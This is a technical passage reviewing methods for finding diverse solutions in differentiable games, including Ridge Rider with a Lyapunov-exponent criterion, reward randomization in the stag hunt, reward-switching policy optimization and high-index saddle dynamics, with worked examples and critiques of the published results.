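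*Using Bifurcations for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (Lorraine, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper that preceded the full method, constructs an example by mixing a small prisoner's dilemma, with a weight of 0.25, and matching pennies, with a weight of 0.75. In the small dilemma, each player has a single parameter, the chance of cooperating after the other player has cooperated. The small dilemma alone has real eigenvalues and an ordinary saddle between its two solutions. The mixture has two solutions, one where both players cooperate and one where both act at random. The researchers describe the boundary between them as a Hopf bifurcation.

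There is no saddle near that boundary, so Ridge Rider's starting point doesn't lead to both solutions. Branching at the boundary leads to both if LOLA takes over afterwards. Simultaneous gradient descent always ends with both players cooperating, because the random solution has imaginary eigenvalues, as in matching pennies. The boundary between the solutions therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the game. The example shows that searching for boundaries can work, but it doesn't show that this game needs such a search, because LOLA also finds both solutions from ordinary starting points.

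### Measuring how fast runs separate

Since a small gradient doesn't identify these boundaries, Lorraine and colleagues look for starting points where neighbouring runs separate quickly. Their measure is a version of the Lyapunov exponent, which in dynamical systems is the long-run rate at which neighbouring paths separate. The long-run rate is no use for this search, because every start that leads to the same solution has the same value, which leaves no slope to climb. They therefore average over only k steps:

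λₖ(ω₀, d) = (1/k) Σ log ‖Jⱼd‖², summed over steps j = 0 to k − 1

Here ω₀ is the joint starting point of both players, d is a displacement of length 1, and Jⱼ is the optimizer's Jacobian at step j. For simultaneous gradient descent, Jⱼ is the identity minus the step size times the game Hessian. The sum is written as in Lorraine's thesis; the conference paper's version has one term too many. The maximum exponent is the largest value over all directions d.

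The method averages the matrices JⱼᵀJⱼ and branches along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. These matrices are symmetric even when Jⱼ is not, so the direction is always real. For more than one step, the logarithm of this eigenvalue is only an upper bound on the exponent, because an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. At a saddle of a single loss, with a small step size and k = 1, the direction is the Hessian eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, which Ridge Rider also ranks first.

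The number of steps matters because a single step measures only local curvature. Take this loss with one parameter:

L(x) = ¼x⁴ − x³ − 2x²

The loss has minima at x = −1 and x = 4, and the boundary between the regions that lead to them is at x = 0. The curvature is −4 at the boundary but −7 at x = 1, so the one-step exponent is largest at x = 1, well inside the region that leads to 4. With a step size of 0.05, the exponent's maximum moves to about x = 0.2 over ten steps and about x = 0.03 over twenty. Longer runs locate the boundary better because a starting point near it stays in the region of negative curvature for longer.

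Lorraine and colleagues found the same pattern on the small prisoner's dilemma, where the one-step exponent didn't reveal the boundary but exponents computed over more steps did. Over very many steps, however, the exponent changes too sharply for a gradient search to follow, so they recommend a moderate number, such as ten.

The formula also has a weakness that doesn't appear with only one parameter. It applies each Jacobian to the original displacement d, but a real displacement changes direction during a run. Suppose A's loss is ¼x² − 2xy, B's is ¼y², and the step size is 1. Each step replaces x with ½x + 2y and halves y. The maximum exponent is about 1.5 for any k, which suggests rapid separation. But two runs that start 1 apart in y are only 0.04 apart after ten steps, and every run ends at the same solution. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the researchers branched only along directions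 where J had an eigenvalue larger than 1. That condition would exclude this example, because both eigenvalues are ½.

### Choosing a start and following the branches

Generalized Ridge Rider begins with gradient ascent on the maximum exponent. This requires differentiating through the whole calculation, including the k optimizer steps and the choice of d. In the mixed game, ascent reached the boundary from a variety of starting points on a grid. A random d didn't show the boundary clearly, but a d found with a few rounds of power iteration did. Finding a new d at every step worked best but took the most computation.

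One large exponent guarantees separation in only one direction. To get several useful branches from one starting point, the researchers also tried optimizing several perpendicular directions together. Maximizing the sum of their exponents produced starting points from which runs separated extremely fast in a few directions but slowly converged in others. Maximizing the smallest exponent worked better. In the full prisoner's dilemma, it produced starting points from which runs separated in every direction.

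From the chosen start, the method moves both ways along each separating direction. It can take one large step, or many small ones until the direction's alignment with the joint gradient reverses. The length of the move matters because the search usually ends near a boundary, not exactly on it. In the one-parameter example, the ten-step exponent gives a start of 0.2, so a copy has to move more than 0.2 to the left before it can reach the minimum at −1. A move that is much too long may skip nearby solutions.

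After this first move, an ordinary optimizer takes over, either simultaneous gradient descent or LOLA. In Ridge Rider, by contrast, the copies keep following their ridges until a stopping rule is met. The method can branch again if the optimizer stops at a point where its Jacobian still has eigenvalues larger than 1.

### Results on the prisoner's dilemma

In the full game, each player's five parameters are the chances of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Future losses count for less than immediate ones. The researchers calculated the expected losses exactly, without sampling. Two players who always cooperate each have a loss of 1, and two who always defect each have a loss of 2.

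Always defecting is one equilibrium. Another is tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Lorraine and colleagues treat these as the two main outcomes and compare methods by the range of losses each method reaches. The table gives player A's results. Its last column shows how often A cooperates after a round in which A cooperated and B defected.

| Search | Loss | Cooperates on the first move | Cooperates after B defected |
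|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned start, simultaneous descent | 1.000 to 2.000 | 0.003 to 0.999 | 0.004 to 0.884 |
| Tuned start, LOLA | 1.000 to 2.000 | 0.002 to 0.999 | 0.001 to 0.910 |
| 20 random starts, simultaneous descent | 1.997 to 1.998 | 0.043 to 0.194 | 0.041 to 0.143 |
| 20 random starts, LOLA | 1.000 to 1.396 | 0.000 to 1.000 | 0.000 to 0.966 |
| Branching at one random start | 2.000 only | 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.003 to 0.007 |

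The ten parameters allow at most ten directions and 20 branches, so the baselines use 20 random starts. The tuned start reaches both outcomes with either optimizer. The random starts all end close to mutual defection with simultaneous descent, but none gets near it with LOLA.

However, the two sets of random starts together cover losses from 1.000 to 1.998. Running both optimizers would find both outcomes in 40 runs, without calculating any exponents. The tuned start has the advantage of needing only one optimizer and at most 20 branches, but this comparison leaves out the computation needed to find the start.

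The random starts are also a rather weak baseline. The first row shows that simultaneous descent reaches cooperation from some points, so random starts fail only because such points are uncommon under the sampling distribution. They could still make up as much as about 14% of that distribution, even though 20 attempts found none, and a few dozen more starts might have found one. More varied starting policies, especially some that cooperate often, could also have helped.

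The range of losses is also weak evidence of how many solutions the method found, since one cooperative branch and 19 selfish ones would give the same range. It also doesn't establish that any of the policies reciprocate, which Lorraine and colleagues claim. Any two players who cooperate on the first move and after mutual cooperation have a loss of 1, whatever they would do after a defection. A tit-for-tat player should almost never cooperate after its opponent defected, and should almost always cooperate after it defected while its opponent cooperated. The published ranges include such values for each parameter separately, but don't show whether a single policy combines them. A list of the final policies, or their losses against a player who always defects, would settle whether any of them reciprocate.

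### What the exponent adds

The last row of the table is the researchers' evidence that the tuning matters. Branching at an untuned random start gave the same solution every time. We would expect this because all 20 random starts led to defection, and a short move from one of them will usually lead there too. This result shows that branching alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the exponent is the right way to choose a start.

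The 2021 workshop paper contains a more useful comparison. Lorraine and colleagues started from an approximate saddle with high entropy, which they chose using the same kind of objective as Ridge Rider's, and didn't calculate an exponent. Their branches also had losses from 1.000 to 2.000, and the ranges of the five cooperation probabilities had endpoints within 0.01 of those in the first row of the table.

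So the exponent added no visible benefit to the prisoner's dilemma results. The researchers used the one-step exponent there, which had failed to reveal the boundary in the small dilemma. It may have succeeded in the full game because it steered the players away from near-certain policies, whose derivatives are tiny, and towards balanced ones like the high-entropy start.

The exponent is more useful in the mixed game, where no saddle lies near the boundary, but that game has only two parameters. The workshop paper reports that complex eigenvalues cross the imaginary axis during training on the full dilemma, so similar boundaries may exist there. Reaching one and finding a solution that branching from the high-entropy saddle misses would be better evidence for the exponent than the published table.

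### Ensembles of generative networks

Lorraine and colleagues also calculated exponents for GANs, whose game Hessians are too large to store. The networks had to learn a distribution made of several separate clusters. GANs often reproduce only some of them, so an ensemble of networks that learn different clusters should fit the data better than any single network.

The researchers calculated the ten-step exponent at random initial weights, branched in the top five directions, and trained one GAN from each branch. They tried six combinations of initial weight scale and step size, with ten restarts for each. The table gives the averages. A log-probability closer to zero means a better fit.

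| Step size | Initial scale | Exponent | Log-probability of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.571 | −10,846 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.849 | −12,321 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.012 | −23,459 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 6.485 | −13,691 |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.952 | −16,342 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.053 | −46,659 |

At each step size, ensembles with larger exponents perform better, but this pattern doesn't hold across step sizes. The second-best ensemble has an exponent of only 0.849 and outperforms one with an exponent of 6.485. The conference paper concludes that a large exponent aligns with the regions that give the strongest ensembles, but Lorraine weakens this to "may align" in the thesis.

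Even the pattern within a step size has another plausible explanation. Initial weights that are much too large make almost any network train badly, and a scale of 0.1 may suit these GANs. A fairer test would keep the settings fixed and check whether restarts with larger exponents produce better ensembles. The researchers ran ten restarts for each setting but report only averages and standard deviations.

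The best ensemble scored −10,846, while the best single GAN in it scored −12,861. This suggests that the five networks had learned different parts of the data. But five GANs trained from independent random weights might have done so too, and the experiment doesn't include that control.

The GAN experiment also leaves out the main part of the method, the search for a better starting point. The researchers measured the exponent only at random starts, and branching at a random start failed in the prisoner's dilemma. If it works for GANs, either the random starts happen to be near useful boundaries or the differences between the networks have some other cause.

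The most practical result is that the exponent takes little computation. Calculating one took fewer than 1,000 evaluations of both players' gradients, while training an ensemble of five took about 50,000. If the exponent does predict which starts are worth branching from, a user could screen dozens of them with the computation needed to train one ensemble. Searching for a start by gradient ascent is harder, and Lorraine writes that scaling to GANs was challenging, especially when optimizing the exponent.

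### Limits and later use

The method depends on an optimizer that converges. With too large a step size, LOLA circled one of the solutions in the mixed game without reaching it, and the exponent then highlighted boundaries between complicated circling paths instead of boundaries between solutions. Lorraine's thesis gives no guarantees for this case, for noisy gradients, or for solutions at infinitely large parameter values. The last case matters for policies built from logits, because a player defects with certainty only when a logit is infinite.

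Users also have to choose the number of steps k and the distance to move before the optimizer takes over. On games with two parameters, a plot of the exponent makes both choices fairly easy. The researchers extended this check to random two-dimensional slices of the full prisoner's dilemma and of a GAN. The exponent again peaked near places where runs separated, though the peaks were less clear for the GAN. Users have no such plot for a full-sized network, so they can only tell whether a move has crossed a boundary by training the copy and comparing its behaviour with the others.

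Later work seems to use this branching criterion rarely. Lorraine's thesis repeats the experiments and concludes that the method still needs strong use cases, meaning games where people want several different solutions.

One possible test case is a six-player game in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026). The players can settle into groups of three and three, four and two, or five and one. With one distribution of resources, 3% of starts lead to the five-and-one outcome in one setting and 8% in another. Twenty random starts would miss a 3% outcome more than half the time, but 100 would find it about 95% of the time. To be useful here, Generalized Ridge Rider would have to find it reliably with less computation than 100 ordinary runs. A game with much rarer outcomes would be a better test of the method.

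None of the experiments tests whether branching more than once helps. In the prisoner's dilemma, every branch leaves from the same starting point, and the optimizer then finishes the run without branching again. This is enough if branches from that point can reach every solution of interest, but in a game with more than two solutions, some may be reachable only by branching again at another saddle.

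## A stag hunt: solutions that lie behind another saddle

Which solutions a branching search can find may depend on the saddle it starts from. This loss shows how, with two parameters and a constant a > 0:

L(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + y²(y − a)²

Replacing x with −x doesn't change it. The gradient is zero at nine points, four of which are equally good minima:

| Points | Loss | Curvature along x | Curvature along y | Index |
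|---|---|---|---|---|
| (±1, 0) and (±1, a) | 0 | 8 | 2a² | 0 |
| (0, 0) and (0, a) | 1 | −4 | 2a² | 1 |
| (±1, a/2) | a⁴/16 | 8 | −a² | 1 |
| (0, a/2) | 1 + a⁴/16 | −4 | −a² | 2 |

### Two symmetric starts on the same loss

The only ridge at (0, 0) is along x. The Hessian is diagonal everywhere, so the eigenvectors never change direction, and the two copies go straight to (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Neither point has any negative curvature, so the search ends there, having found two of the four minima.

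The point (0, a/2) has two ridges, one along x and one along y. The copies that follow x arrive at (−1, a/2) and (1, a/2), where the loss still curves down along y, so each branches again and finds both minima on its side. The copies that follow y arrive at (0, 0) and (0, a) and branch again along x. This search finds all four minima, each twice, and takes 12 rides instead of two.

Both starting points have zero gradient, and the reflection in x leaves both in place, so a user who knows only that symmetry can't tell from the definition which one is the symmetric start. Replacing y with a − y also leaves the loss unchanged, but this symmetry is easier to overlook. Parker-Holder and colleagues require the start to respect every symmetry, which rules out (0, 0) and leaves (0, a/2).

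But a small change to the loss removes that way out. Suppose the part that depends on y is now ¼y⁴ − (4/3)y³ + (3/2)y², whose slope is zero at y = 0, 1 and 3. The reflection in x is then the only ordinary symmetry, and (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3) all satisfy the definition. Of these, only (0, 1) has index 2 and leads to all four minima. A search from (0, 0) finds the two minima with a loss of 0 and misses the two with a loss of −2.25.

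Lorraine and colleagues suggest choosing the point with the most negative curvature in total, which would be (0, 1). But the user first has to find all the candidates, and the easiest search misses the good one. Minimising the loss along the line of symmetry always ends at a local minimum on that line, whereas (0, 1) is a local maximum. In the original loss, descending along x = 0 likewise leads to (0, 0) or (0, a). Minimising the length of the gradient works better, since it reaches (0, a/2) from any y between 0.21a and 0.79a.

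Even ordinary gradient descent can find all four minima if it starts from random points close to (0, a/2). It reaches each minimum a quarter of the time, so finding them all takes about eight runs on average.

### The stag hunt

The stag hunt is a game in which the start matters for the same reason. Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, study versions with a severe penalty for hunting the stag alone. One of them has these payoffs:

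| A player's payoff | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 4 | −50 |
| Hunts hare | 3 | 1 |

If both players hunt stag, neither can gain by switching alone, and the same is true if both hunt hare. These are the game's two stable solutions, and each player's payoff is four times as large in the first.

Let p and q be the two players' probabilities of hunting stag. The slope of the first player's expected payoff along p is

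4q − 50(1 − q) − 3q − (1 − q) = 52q − 51

So hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner does so with a probability above 51/52, or about 98%. When both players hunt stag with exactly that probability, both slopes are zero, and this point is the mixed equilibrium. If each player has one logit, the only uphill ridge there raises or lowers both logits together, with a curvature of 0.0185. Following the ridge from this saddle leads to stag in one direction and hare in the other.

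At the uniform policy, where p = q = ½, both slopes are −25, so gradient ascent goes to hare. Branches that start there also miss the stag solution, because a small step in any direction before gradient ascent isn't enough to change the outcome.

The result again depends on how the user searches for the starting point. In their decision-tree experiments, Parker-Holder and colleagues found it by maximising entropy, which in the stag hunt gives the uniform policy. Minimising the length of the joint gradient from there would instead lead to the mixed equilibrium. Their combined objective, gradient length minus λ times entropy, gives a point between the two. With λ = 1, its minimum is at p = q = 0.948, still on the hare side, and the mixed equilibrium is a local minimum only for λ below about 0.18. A search along p = q for the largest one-step Lyapunov exponent would also stop on the hare side,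 near 0.61.

A copy that starts at the uniform policy can still reach stag if the stopping rule lets it follow its ridge far enough. The ridge there also changes both logits together, and each logit has to rise by 3.93 to pass the mixed equilibrium. Until then, the gradient points against the ridge direction, so a rule that requires the two to agree stops the copy immediately. But if both players choose stag with probability p, each one's expected payoff is 52p² − 49p + 1, which rises steadily from −10.5 at the uniform policy to 4 when both always choose stag. A rule that only checks whether the payoff is still improving would let the copy continue to stag.

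### How often random starts find the stag

With small steps on p and q themselves, a start leads to stag only if p + q is greater than 102/52, because the sum moves away from that value while the difference between p and q shrinks. We can therefore calculate the share of random starts that succeed. The table gives this share for the four penalties that Tang and colleagues tested, with the other payoffs unchanged.

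| Payoff for hunting stag alone | Mixed equilibrium | Random starts that reach stag | Upper limit from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 4.1% | 26.5% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 0.41% | 8.9% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 0.074% | 3.8% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 0.019% | 2.0% |

The last column comes from a theorem in their paper. Call the payoffs a (both hunt stag), b (hare against stag), c (stag alone) and d (both hunt hare), and let a − b = ε(d − c) with ε between 0 and 1. The theorem says the chance of reaching stag is at most (2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²). The proof counts every start in which at least one player is above the mixed equilibrium, but most of these still end at hare. The exact chance is 2ε²/(1 + ε)². The difference is large for rare solutions, because the number of restarts needed grows like 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. With a payoff of −50, one run in 1,352 succeeds.

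Tang and colleagues also ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, ten times on each version. It rarely reached stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

### When two solutions have a saddle between them

The mountain-pass theorem describes when a saddle must exist between two solutions. Every continuous path between two isolated minima has a maximum loss. Let c be the infimum of these maxima over all such paths. If the loss is smooth and grows without bound as the parameters become large in any direction, the theorem guarantees a point of zero gradient with loss c, other than the two minima. If the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues at any such point, at least one of these points has index 1.

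The theorem doesn't require this saddle to be symmetric. In the loss at the start of this section, the saddle between (−1, 0) and (−1, a) is at (−1, a/2), which is not on the line x = 0.

It doesn't guarantee that the saddle leads down to both minima either. With a = 1, the lowest route from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) peaks at a loss of 1, at either (0, 0) or (0, 1). But the copies from (0, 0) go to (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and those from (0, 1) go to (−1, 1) and (1, 1). No saddle of index 1 leads to both ends of the route, so a search has to pass through more than one of them, or start at (0, ½) and branch twice.

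Without the growth condition, there may be no saddle at all. The loss

L(x, y) = (x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)²

has minima at (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and no other point of zero gradient. The highest loss on a path between them can be as close to 2 as we like, but getting closer requires ever larger values of y, so the pass is infinitely far away. The decision trees are similar, since they can have several rewarded leaves but have no saddle at finite logits. In supervised learning, a penalty on the squared size of the weights is enough to restore the growth condition, if the rest of the loss can't become arbitrarily negative.

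Two solutions can be reached from the same saddle even if no symmetry relates them. No symmetry of the stag hunt maps stag onto hare, but the mixed equilibrium leads to both, just as the ridge on the uneven decision tree led to two leaves with different payoffs. A solution is hidden when no chain of branches leads to it from the chosen start. A user can then change the loss so that the same start leads elsewhere, or search for another saddle.

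### Changing the payoffs during training

Tang and colleagues draw several random versions of the reward, train a pair of players on each by policy gradient, and then score all the pairs on the original game. The best pair can continue training on the original reward, which also tests whether its policy is stable there.

This works on the stag hunt because the payoffs determine where the mixed equilibrium is. If the only reward is 4 points for hunting the stag together, the slope becomes 4q, which is never negative, and players who start at the uniform policy go to stag. But they must be almost certain to hunt stag before the original payoffs return. If the payoffs return when each player hunts stag 97% of the time, the players are still on the hare side of the mixed equilibrium and will go back to hunting hare.

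According to a second theorem in the paper, if each payoff is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and the players start at random, N draws find the stag solution with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. The 0.6 is slightly too low. The proof counts a draw as a success if both players start by moving towards stag, but when a < b and c > d, such players can end up making different choices. The success rate per draw is 3/8, so the constant should be 0.625. In a quarter of the draws, hunting stag is better whatever the partner does. In another quarter, matching the partner is better, and the players are as likely to settle on stag as on hare. In the remaining half, they never both settle on stag.

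The corrected probability is 1 − 0.625ᴺ, so ten draws still succeed 99.1% of the time. Random restarts with the original payoffs would need about 6,350 runs to do as well.

An experiment with exactly the payoffs 4, 3, −50 and 1 supports this. The players hunted for ten rounds and could see both choices from the previous round. The best possible total for the two players is 80. Players trained on the original payoffs scored 20, which means they always hunted hare. Other players trained on one of four changed versions of the payoffs, then played the original game without further training. Those rewarded only for hunting the stag together averaged 74.76. Players from a second version again hunted hare, and those from the other two scored −470 and −453 because they usually made different choices.

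A simpler change would also have worked in the one-round game. If each player receives the sum of both payoffs, the slope becomes 104q − 49, and the mixed equilibrium moves to 0.47. The uniform policy is then just on the stag side of it, so a single run is enough.

Tang and colleagues treat such sharing as a special case of their method, and show why it may not be enough in *Agar.io*, an online game where players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two trained players can surround fast-moving prey together, but the larger one can also eat its partner. In a version without a penalty for losing mass, players with fully shared rewards learned to let themselves be eaten and averaged 4.6 on the original reward. Reward randomization followed by further training reached 8.9, compared with 3.3 for the best of several runs on the original reward. With the penalty, the gain was much smaller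 (4.3 compared with 3.8). Each figure is an average over only three random seeds.

The main limitation is that users need to know what the reward consists of. The method varies the weights of known events, such as catching the monster together or eating an apple, so someone has to list these events and decide how far the weights may vary. If the reward comes from an unknown formula or a human judge, there are no weights to vary. The method also needs a separate training run for each draw of the weights. In *Agar.io*, Tang and colleagues trained for 40 million steps on changed rewards, then 3 million to adapt the value function and 17 million on the original reward. They gave ordinary policy gradient the same total of 60 million steps.

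### Rewarding only what earlier policies would not do

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, avoid the need to list reward features. They train policies one after another. The first learns normally. For each later policy, the algorithm checks how likely every sampled trajectory τ is under each earlier policy πⱼ, and accepts it only if

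−Σ log πⱼ(action | state) ≥ δ, summed over the steps of τ

An accepted trajectory earns its normal reward, while a rejected one earns only a bonus for differing from the earlier policies, so the learner gains nothing by repeating a known strategy.

In the one-round stag hunt, this makes the stag easier to find, though it is still hard. If the first policy always hunts hare, hunting hare again earns roughly nothing, but hunting stag alone still earns −50. The slope becomes 54q − 50, which moves the mixed equilibrium from 0.981 to 0.926. The share of random starts that reach the stag rises from 0.074% to 1.1%, but the uniform policy still leads to hare.

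The bonus has more effect in longer games, where a trajectory with only a few stag hunts may still be too similar to the earlier policy. The algorithm then ignores the loss of 50 and gives the bonus for each of these hunts, so both players can hunt stag more and more often before the real payoffs start to count. If the threshold δ is too low, the real payoffs return while the players are still on the hare side of the saddle.

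Zhou and colleagues tested the method on two grid games that resemble a stag hunt. In *Monster-Hunt*, agents gain 5 points each for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone, and gain 2 for eating an apple. Over 20 successive policies, the method found four types of strategy: eating apples, waiting for the monster together in a corner, waiting together at an edge, and chasing it together, which is the best. Restarted policy gradient found only the apple-eating strategy. Reward randomization never found the strategy of waiting at an edge, even though it had access to the reward features.

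In *Escalation*, two players earn a point whenever they step on a moving light together, and the penalty for being abandoned grows with every shared step. The method's second policy cooperated throughout. Of the other methods, only reward randomization found a cooperative solution.

In the *Monster-Hunt* ablations, almost all trajectories without the bonus remained too similar to the apple strategy to give the learner much useful data. The bonus for unusual actions wasn't enough for the learner to find the chase. It also needed a bonus for reaching states where a model trained on earlier policies predicted the reward badly.

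On each of two StarCraft II maps, the method found four visually distinct winning strategies in four runs, while the other methods found one to three. This evidence is weaker than that from the grid games because people judged the differences by eye. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable numerical measure may not exist for such a complex game.

The method compares well with branching along ridges because it checks behaviour directly. Zhou and colleagues mention Ridge Rider but don't test it, arguing that Hessian estimates can be extremely inaccurate in complex reinforcement learning. Their own method needs a full training run for each new strategy, and the runs can't happen in parallel because each depends on the earlier ones. The user also has to tune the threshold for each task, although this is easier with a formula that scales it by how much a random policy differs from the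 earlier one.

The result may also not be a solution of the original game. A policy can settle exactly on the threshold, only as different from its predecessors as the rule requires, and would move back toward them if the rule were removed. Training it further on the original reward alone would reveal this.

### Climbing to a saddle before descending

Physicists and chemists have a similar problem when they want to know how a material can move from one stable state to another. They search for saddles directly. High-index saddle dynamics, one such method, looks for a saddle with a chosen index k by climbing along the k directions of lowest curvature and descending along all the others. Yin, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Hybrid Newton–BFGS High-index Saddle Dynamics for Accelerating Saddle-point Searches*, write the basic step as

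x ← x − β(∇E − 2 Σ vᵢ(vᵢ · ∇E)), summed over i = 1 to k

Here E is the energy, which corresponds to the loss, β is the step size, and v₁ to vₖ are approximate eigenvectors of the Hessian for its k lowest eigenvalues. Subtracting twice the gradient's component along each vᵢ reverses the gradient in those directions, so the step moves uphill along them. The method updates the eigenvectors after every step.

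Unlike Ridge Rider, it is designed to stop at points of zero gradient, and it can go up as well as down. To search upwards from a known saddle, the user moves slightly along a direction of positive curvature and runs the dynamics with a larger k. To search downwards, the user moves slightly along a direction of negative curvature and uses a smaller k. The resulting map of zero-gradient points and the routes between them is called a solution landscape.

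On the loss at the start of this section, an upward search can make up for a bad starting point. From (0, 0), a small move towards positive y followed by a run with k = 2 climbs to (0, a/2), and downward searches from there lead to all four minima. If the small move is towards negative y instead, the loss keeps rising and the search never ends. An upward search can also start near a known minimum. If a is less than 2, the gentlest curvature at (1, 0) is along y, so a run with k = 1 from a slightly larger y climbs to (1, a/2), and a downward search from the far side of that point reaches (1, a).

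The same method finds the missing saddle in the stag hunt. The signs are reversed because payoffs are rewards, so a run with k = 1 goes against the gradient along the uphill ridge. From the uniform policy, it raises both players' logits until they reach the mixed equilibrium. Branching from there gives both stag and hare. This calculation assumes that the players stay equal, which makes the matrix of derivatives symmetric. When the players differ, the matrix generally isn't symmetric, and the user needs an extension such as the one in *Searching the solution landscape by generalized high-index saddle dynamics* (2020), which works for dynamical systems that don't follow the gradient of a single energy.

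The last part of the climb is slow because the curvature along the ridge is only 0.0185 at the mixed equilibrium, compared with 3.25 at the uniform policy. With a step size of 0.1, halving the remaining distance takes about 375 steps. To speed this up, Yin and colleagues divide each climbing component by the size of its curvature, as Newton's method does. In the stag hunt, three such steps take the logits from 3.5 to within 0.002 of their target of 3.93. There are usually far too many descending directions to treat this way, so they estimate the curvature in those directions from changes in the gradient between steps. They prove that, under certain conditions, the full method converges faster than any fixed rate close to a saddle without flat directions.

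A standard example of a solution landscape is a liquid crystal in a square box. Its rod-shaped molecules tend to lie along the walls and parallel to one another, but they can't do both in all four corners at once. A large enough box has six common stable patterns. In two of them the molecules line up along a diagonal, and in the other four they turn by 180 degrees between opposite walls. Rotating or reflecting the square can turn one pattern into another in the same group, but never a diagonal pattern into one of the other four, so the two groups are different solutions and not relabelled copies. Another pattern, with a cross along both diagonals, has every symmetry of the square. It is stable in a very small box and becomes a saddle in a larger one.

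*Construction of a Pathway Map on a Complicated Energy Landscape*, a 2020 study, used saddle dynamics to map the states of this system from saddles down to stable patterns. Searching downwards from the cross is much like what Ridge Rider does from its symmetric start. The upward search provides a way to continue when such a start doesn't lead to every solution. Yin and colleagues also use both kinds of search on a liquid-crystal model to compare the number of steps and the time that different versions of the method need.

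### What a complete map would take

A search for a saddle of index k has to store and correct k eigenvectors at once, whereas a ride follows only one. Each correction needs at least one Hessian-vector product per eigenvector. In a network with a billion parameters, one eigenvector takes 4 GB, so a search for a saddle of index 100 would need 400 GB for the eigenvectors alone. The user also has to choose k without knowing which indices lead to new solutions.

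The number of saddles can be a bigger problem. If a loss is a sum of d separate terms like (x² − 1)², one per parameter, it has 2ᵈ minima and 3ᵈ points of zero gradient. With ten parameters, 1,024 of the 59,049 points of zero gradient are minima. Mapping all of these points therefore takes far more work than finding the minima, and a user who wants only a few different solutions has to decide which saddles to skip.

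It is also hard to know when a map is complete. *Improved high-index saddle dynamics for finding saddle points and solution landscape* (2025) combines the climbing method with ordinary gradient flow. In theory, this can construct the whole landscape if it has finitely many zero-gradient points, which the paper describes as a partial answer to the completeness question. A simple count can detect some gaps. If a loss grows in every direction and has no flat directions at its zero-gradient points, the number of those points with an even index minus the number with an odd index is always 1. The loss at the start of this section has five with an even index and four with an odd index. But the partial map from (0, 0), with two minima and one saddle, also gives 2 − 1 = 1, so a map can pass this test and still be incomplete.

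Neural networks usually don't meet the finiteness condition, because rescaling or duplicated units can produce curves of points with zero gradient. *Convergence of high-index saddle dynamics for degenerate saddle points on critical manifolds* (2026) extends the convergence theory to such sets. This supports using the method near them, but a search could still visit many points on the same curve where the network computes the same function.

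Researchers have begun to try saddle dynamics on neural networks, but so far not to look for solutions that ordinary training misses. Yin and colleagues include a small network whose loss has a connected set of saddles, and report that their method reaches this set faster and more accurately than earlier versions. They start close to a saddle they had constructed, so the experiment measures only convergence. *SaddleScape V1.0* (2026), a Python package for building solution landscapes, makes it easier to search for missed solutions. A useful experiment would start from a trained classifier, climb to a nearby saddle and descend on the other side, then compare the two classifiers' outputs on unfamiliar images. It should also give ordinary restarts the same computation, since the climb is worthwhile only if restarts rarely find the same solutions.
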